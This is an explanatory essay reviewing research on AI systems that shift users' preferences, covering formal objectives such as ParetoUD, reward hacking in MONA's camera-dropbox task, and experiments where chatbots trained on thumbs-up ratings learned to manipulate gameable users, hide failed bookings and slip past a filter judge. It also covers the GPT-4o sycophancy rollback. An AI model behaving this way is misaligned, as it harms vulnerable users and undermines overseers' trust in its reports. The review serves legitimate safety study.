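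In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when the approval comes from a trained model instead of a perfect overseer. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid, but it can block a camera and score twice. In the data Farquhar's team released, agents trained with ordinary RL cheated 91.5% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approval model, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence of safety because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, and an agent that has barely learned the task has had little chance to learn to cheat.

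### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The table gives the best policy under each for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for Derek, who starts with his ambition.

| Objective | Who judges each step | Bob | Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at that step | Influence | Do nothing | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
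| Final | The person as they are at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | Do nothing | Influence | Lock-in, or a life the person comes to dislike |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been at that step under inaction | Do nothing | Influence | Cannot improve on natural development, and can still influence |
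| Constrained real-time | The current person, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence too |
| Myopic | The current person, one step ahead | Do nothing | Influence | Permits clickbait and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose correctly |
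| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Do nothing | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The final-reward objective permits the most influence. Even with a horizon of one, it favours showing Bob the content, because the conspiracy theorist he becomes rates that step +100, while natural Bob rates inaction only +10. The natural-shift objective resembles part of the 2022 penalty. It fails in Derek's case because he would keep his ambition under inaction, and the objective then evaluates every step by that ambition.

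The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the team's own proposals. ParetoUD tries to permit good influence without defining it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π when a single reward function R_θ judges every step. The policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

where π_noop is the inaction policy. In other words, no version of the person would rather the AI had done nothing. The AI must then choose a UD policy that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other UD policy is at least as good under every θ and better under at least one.

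ParetoUD can permit an AI to influence a person's preferences. Suppose Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore lets the AI encourage either career and rules out inaction.

In Bob's case, only inaction passes the ParetoUD test. One act of influence, wherever it comes in the sequence, lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points, since he gets −100 instead of +10, and his reward function gives him no way to make up the loss. The conspiracy theorist would gain 200 points from the same act, but under ParetoUD one version's gain can't offset another's loss. The test also covers every cognitive state the AI could bring about, so a helpful action can fail because of a state that only manipulation could produce.

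ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In an example from the paper's appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, even though Charlie's real-time reward falls from −1 to −5. This appears to be because each reward function evaluates both policies at its own fixed level of anxiety, so the added anxiety cancels out. Carroll and colleagues write that ParetoUD guarantees no harm to any version of the person, but that holds only if making someone anxious does not itself count as a harm.

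### Could a ninth objective work?

The failure of eight objectives does not prove that every objective must fail, but the researchers also make a broader argument, using Bob's numbers in a different example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. Once energised, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100. The two problems are mathematically identical, yet many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but would not let the AI convert Bob. If those intuitions are right, no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both cases.

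Carroll and colleagues partly accept the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that designers could elicit every morally relevant detail from people and encode it as reward. Their argument allows for good objectives in narrow settings, where a designer knows which story applies. The problem is serious for a general assistant or a social media feed, which has to handle cases like Bob's and Diana's with a single objective.

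### Objections to the model

All these examples are tiny, and the researchers chose the numbers. They reply that one counterexample is enough to show that an objective can fail, and that a person might plausibly report the values they chose. This is a fair defence of their claims, though the examples cannot show how often such failures would occur.

Good evidence shows that the judgements designers collect do change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people in three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the 60 comparisons in each session were repeats. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard. Some had come to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to answer more randomly. The DR-MDP does not specify which of these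 counts as a change of reward function. This matters for ParetoUD, because if every tired or distracted answer counted as a new θ, each would get a veto.

The inaction policy is also hard to define. A recommender has to show something, and in the clickbait example the team treats showing ordinary news as inaction, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. They argue that the concept is still useful for analysis, and that designers should be especially cautious where they cannot say what inaction would be. That advice is reasonable, but three of the eight objectives (natural-shift, constrained and ParetoUD), including both of the team's own proposals, cannot be stated without an inaction policy.

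These objectives match real RLHF only loosely. Standard RLHF resembles final reward if each word-sized piece of text counts as a step, because the rater judges after reading the whole reply, but it resembles the myopic objective if each reply counts as a step. Raters also often judge conversations they took no part in. Carroll and colleagues accept that the correspondence relies on idealised assumptions, for example that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes. Without these assumptions, they argue, training would blend the judgements of many people in many states into a reward function that nobody chose, and they see no reason to expect that function to discourage influence. This is plausible, but it means the theory cannot predict which kind of influence a particular chatbot will learn.

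The last gap is that the model cannot directly express people's preferences about being influenced. R_θ scores what happens in the world, but not the change from one θ to another. It can therefore represent Bob's objection to the content, but not to being converted. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let reward functions evaluate such changes.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, develop this idea. In their framework, the AI maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change them. One limit applies to conflict between the person's layers of preference, such as momentary wants and long-term values, and another to how much the person regrets the outcome at the end. Someone must decide how much conflict and regret to allow. The regret limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a contented conspiracy theorist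 regrets nothing. Protecting Bob would therefore depend on the framework's other requirements, which include protection against manipulation and distorted beliefs.

Kanwal and Tran overstate the problem when they argue that ParetoUD becomes trivial because inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always passes the UD condition, but it fails Pareto efficiency whenever every version of the person would accept something better, as in Taylor's case. They are right that such agreement may be rare.

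### Norms instead of preferences

Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which rejects preferences as the target of alignment altogether. He and his co-authors argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once their preferences change or conflict. They propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role. A narrow tool would follow standards specific to its task, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on those standards.

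This deals well with the cases of Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's role includes urging tired people to exercise, and people who sign up for one usually expect it, but nothing in a news recommender's role justifies turning its readers into conspiracy theorists. Norms can be based on the context behind the numbers, which the eight objectives lack.

The proposal only partly solves the problem of whose preferences count, because people still have to judge what a good assistant would do, their judgements change, and AI systems can influence those judgements too. It is probably still an improvement, because changing a publicly negotiated standard means influencing many people, some of whom may notice, whereas a chatbot that shifts one user's preferences may leave nobody in a position to object. That protection is weaker where AI systems talk to a large share of the public. Carroll and colleagues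 point out that the DR-MDP could represent this case if θ stood for the changing preferences of a whole society.

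## Chatbots trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

The theory of influence incentives cannot predict what a particular chatbot will learn from the people who rate it. To study this experimentally, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful replies, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Companies have commercial reasons to train on user ratings, which are free and reflect what customers enjoy.

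Carroll proposed the project to Marcus Williams at the start of a MATS fellowship. The two share first authorship of the paper, which appeared at the ICLR 2025 machine learning conference. Williams contributed the most to the code and ran most of the experiments. Carroll guided the experiments and did most of the writing.

The team looked for "feedback gaming", their term for getting good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater instead of doing the task well. They avoided the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deep or lasting change in the person. Unlike Bob, whose standards changed when he became a conspiracy theorist, these users mostly keep the same standards, and the chatbot learns to exploit those standards.

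### The training loop

In each round, the chatbot holds thousands of conversations, each from a new starting prompt. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers use its expected rating,

r = 1·P(1) + 2·P(2) + … + 10·P(10)

where P(k) is the probability it gives to the rating k. The top sixteenth of conversations then count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down.

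Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses these labels to make the chatbot more likely to give replies like the good ones and less likely to give replies like the bad ones. Common forms of RLHF need people to compare two replies to the same prompt, but KTO can learn from single good or bad labels, such as those from a thumbs button. The next round starts with the updated chatbot, and training continues until ratings stop rising. Because the labels are relative, the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations is always labeled good, however harmful those conversations are.

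The main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training. The researchers used 128,000 starting prompts in four settings:

| Setting | Starting prompts | What earns a high rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Approval of a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
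| Bookings | 12,800 | No mention of an error | To report failed bookings as successful, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on actions | 25,600 | A good experience after trying something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the booking task, the chatbot's booking tool always fails and the user cannot see the error. In some replies, the chatbot carried on as if nothing had happened and asked for more details, without lying to the user or discouraging them.

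Before training, the chatbot behaved properly except in some of its advice on actions and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because new behaviour arises under KTO only through random variation in the replies, and the best-rated behaviour often contradicted the model's safety training. They saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. Some habits also carried over between settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings.

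### When only 2% of users are gameable

For these first results, the team assumed that every user was gameable, meaning that the chatbot could win their positive feedback by harmful means. That is reasonable for bookings, where nobody can see the error, but not for therapy talk, where many people would value an honest answer. The team therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The chatbot saw notes describing the gameable users as gullible or dependent on its advice, and these users rewarded validation. It saw notes describing the others as independent, and they preferred replies that were supportive but set limits.

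When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated the other 98% properly. It harmed gameable users almost as often as it did when they made up a much larger share of users.

A short calculation shows why the share matters so little. Let g be the share of gameable users. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can follow one policy with gameable users, π_G, and another with everyone else, π_N. Its expected rating is

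J = g · R_G(π_G) + (1 − g) · R_N(π_N)

where R_G and R_N are the average ratings from each group. The best choice of π_G is the same whether g is 50% or 2%. A smaller share only gives the chatbot fewer conversations from which to learn that policy. In the forum post that accompanied the paper, the team accordingly suggests that the absolute number of gameable conversations matters more than their share. A large platform could have plenty of them even if such users are rare.

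If the chatbot cannot tell users apart, it has to treat them all alike. A harmful reply then raises its average rating only if the gain from gameable users, weighted by their share g, exceeds the loss from other users, weighted by 1 − g. If 2% of users are gameable, the gain per gameable user must be more than 49 times the loss per other user. The danger therefore depends on cues that let the chatbot identify gameable users.

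Such cues need not be related to gullibility. In one follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and the only cue separating the two groups was their favourite colour, red or blue. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when they were described as gullible in the notes. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only from the later conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

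### Why average test scores miss it

The researchers tested their trained chatbots on two public benchmarks for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. The sycophancy benchmarks check, for instance, whether a model changes a correct quiz answer after the user suggests a wrong one. Scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained with only gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model.

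These tests contain nothing that identifies a user as gameable, so they do not trigger the behaviour. Even in a test that sampled users in the same proportions as training, a chatbot that harmed every gameable user and nobody else would raise the average rate of harm by only two percentage points.

A reader of the forum post asked whether the tests would reveal the problem if they included gameable users' profiles. The team replied that a company could afford to run such tests regularly on what its chatbot remembers about each user, and that they would probably catch some but not all of the harm. They also guessed that adding the character traits to the benchmark prompts would make the scores much worse, but had not yet tried it. The study therefore shows that ordinary tests are inadequate, but it doesn't show that every affordable test would fail.

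### Safety data and filtering

The team tried to prevent harmful behaviour by mixing examples from public safety datasets into every round of training on user ratings. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. The examples did improve the chatbot's benchmark scores, so a company that relied on those scores would wrongly conclude that the remedy had worked.

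The team also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a written list of principles and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and filtering also failed in two ways.

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge model recognised most of the harmful replies, but the chatbot still learned to produce them. Among the borderline conversations left in the training data, the slightly more harmful ones still got better ratings, and the chatbot extrapolated from that difference. By the end of training, the judge was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's therapy conversations. A company can therefore remove every clearly harmful example and still train a harmful chatbot. The judge would be more useful if it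 blocked replies before they reached users.

In the booking task, the judge caught the chatbot's lies but missed the replies that replaced them, which hid errors by discouraging the user from buying tickets. For example, the chatbot told a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival that subtitles can be tiring and that a shorter film might be a better start. The judge let such replies through even though it had explicit instructions that hiding an error from the user counts as deception. The error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error, which may have made this behaviour easier to learn.

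In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk he gave shortly before the paper came out, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to "whack a mole". Developers can remove one form of manipulation, but the incentive remains and may produce another that is harder to see. He also said that every mitigation the team tried had failed, whereas the paper reported partial success.

An audience member asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could leave them out of training. Carroll thought the idea might have merit, because the chatbot sometimes names the trait that makes a user vulnerable in its reasoning. Excluding gameable users could not solve the booking problem, though, because every user there is gameable.

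### Reasoning that justifies the reward

The team next asked a therapy chatbot, trained with 10% gameable users, to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, which it had never done during training. When the user's notes indicated dependence, the chatbot almost always defended the harmful advice in its scratchpad as good for the user. In one case, the prompt stated that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user painfully, but the chatbot reasoned that the doctors were wrong and recommended the drug. When the researchers gave the same user independent traits, both the reasoning and the advice became sensible.

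Williams and Carroll's team call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after the human habit of justifying what one already wants to do. Training had rewarded the harmful replies, and the reasoning shifted to support them even though the reasoning itself was never rewarded.

Some scratchpads contained plans to manipulate the user, and a few included openly harmful motives. These don't prove intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its answer. The scratchpad instructions also told the model to keep asking why it had its goals until it reached the "root" of its motivation, which encourages it to invent one. In the booking task, adding a scratchpad changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. The chatbot stopped making up confirmations, though it still did not mention the error. The evidence is stronger for intent in the behavioural sense used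 in Carroll's 2023 work on manipulation, because the chatbot reliably adapts its influence to the user.

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) later found motivated reasoning in other tasks, including some unrelated to safety. Carroll now works at OpenAI on questions including whether developers can monitor models through such reasoning.

### How much depends on the simulation

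All the users in the study were simulated. The researchers instructed the gameable users to reward validation, so the chatbot unsurprisingly learned to validate them. They also acknowledge that some of the scenarios are unrealistic, particularly the one in which harmful actions lead to good experiences and better ratings. The more informative results are the ones they did not build in: how quickly the behaviour overcame safety training, how precisely it targeted a small group, and how badly filtering worked.

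Carroll and his co-authors' main defence is that the simulation only has to be realistic for a few users. People may reward agreement, rate a reply before its bad effects appear, or fail to notice a lie. Some may even train a chatbot to misbehave on purpose. This is a convincing argument that gameable users exist, but the 2% result also requires their ratings to be consistent enough to learn from, and something in the conversation to distinguish them from other users. In the experiment, every reply received a rating and every conversation was about a personal problem, whereas real ratings are sparse and cover topics from recipes to code.

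On the forum, a commenter on a draft asked whether such training "can" lead to manipulation or reliably does. The team gave a fair summary of the evidence, answering that it reliably does in their scenarios, which suggests that it can with real users.

In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, the team saw no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two steps, although Carroll's earlier theory implied that long horizons could create stronger incentives to influence people. The team attributes this to unstable training and expects better methods to change the result. They may be right, but the study does not yet support the long-horizon argument. Its main results all come from conversations of one or two steps, which fits the theory's warning that short horizons do not remove the incentive.

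The team did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been expensive and, in settings like therapy, possibly unethical. They point instead to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used real raters in two lower-stakes tasks. In one, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked.

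RLHF raised the raters' approval of the models' outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the outputs' accuracy. Raters accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24.1 points on the question task (with a reward tailored to that task) and 18.3 points on the programming task. On the question task with the tailored reward, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed simple tests.

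Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate of the effect of user feedback, because a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it but may have a lot about a user. The reasoning is plausible, but neither study tested it. Wen and colleagues confirm that ordinary training can teach a model to mislead real people about facts. They did not study whether a model learns to single out vulnerable people or encourage them to harm themselves.

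### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update's changes included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

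OpenAI's tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because of the users' positive response.

As in the study, a chatbot trained partly on users' approval became more agreeable in harmful ways, and both its users' ratings and the standard tests made it look like an improvement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as an established part of how it teaches its models, so their use alone cannot explain the episode. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also reports that an OpenAI model designer attributed unintended effects to the system message, the standing instructions given to the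 model.

The tests also failed for a different reason, because OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, whereas Williams and colleagues ran such tests and found little. There is also no evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users. Its sycophancy was general enough that OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring. A chatbot that behaved badly with only 2% of users might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The episode supports the study's basic claim about approval as a reward, but not its claim about targeting vulnerable users.

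Six months earlier, in his October 2024 talk, Carroll had said that a system that learns from human feedback has an incentive to get positive feedback by any means that work. After the rollback, he told The Washington Post, in *Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind* (2025), that the economic incentives had been clear but that he had not expected major labs to adopt the practice so soon, "because of the clear risks". In a footnote to their forum post, his team had already speculated that OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have begun to train on user feedback, since their models had improved more on user-rated rankings than on fixed tests.

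### What real users reward

Later studies have examined the most important assumption here, that real people reward replies that are bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one more willing to disagree. The sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

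After one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot, users felt about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They still trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. The participants were ordinary adults, so mild gameability seems to be common and not confined to a vulnerable minority. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do and did not train a chatbot on their ratings.

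People like some kinds of sycophancy more than others. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that participants trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious (correlations of about −0.3) and more when they seemed excited (about 0.25). Ratings may therefore teach a chatbot to replace obvious flattery with enthusiastic validation, which would be harder for users to recognise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some ChatGPT users valued its validation as emotional support, while others feared it would reinforce bad decisions. A company cannot tell from a thumbs up whether it is rewarding emotional support or the reinforcement of a bad decision.

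The closest evidence from a deployed chatbot is in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

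In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received thumbs up more often than average. Feedback gaming depends on this pattern, which appears here in real ratings. However, the finding is a correlation, and Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless, and it sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. Replacing users' ratings with more careful evaluation may therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

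Outside researchers could not have done this analysis, because they have no access to the conversations. Carroll raised the same concern with The Washington Post, saying that if a chatbot behaved badly with only a small fraction of users, most people would see reasonable answers and only the company could detect the bad ones.
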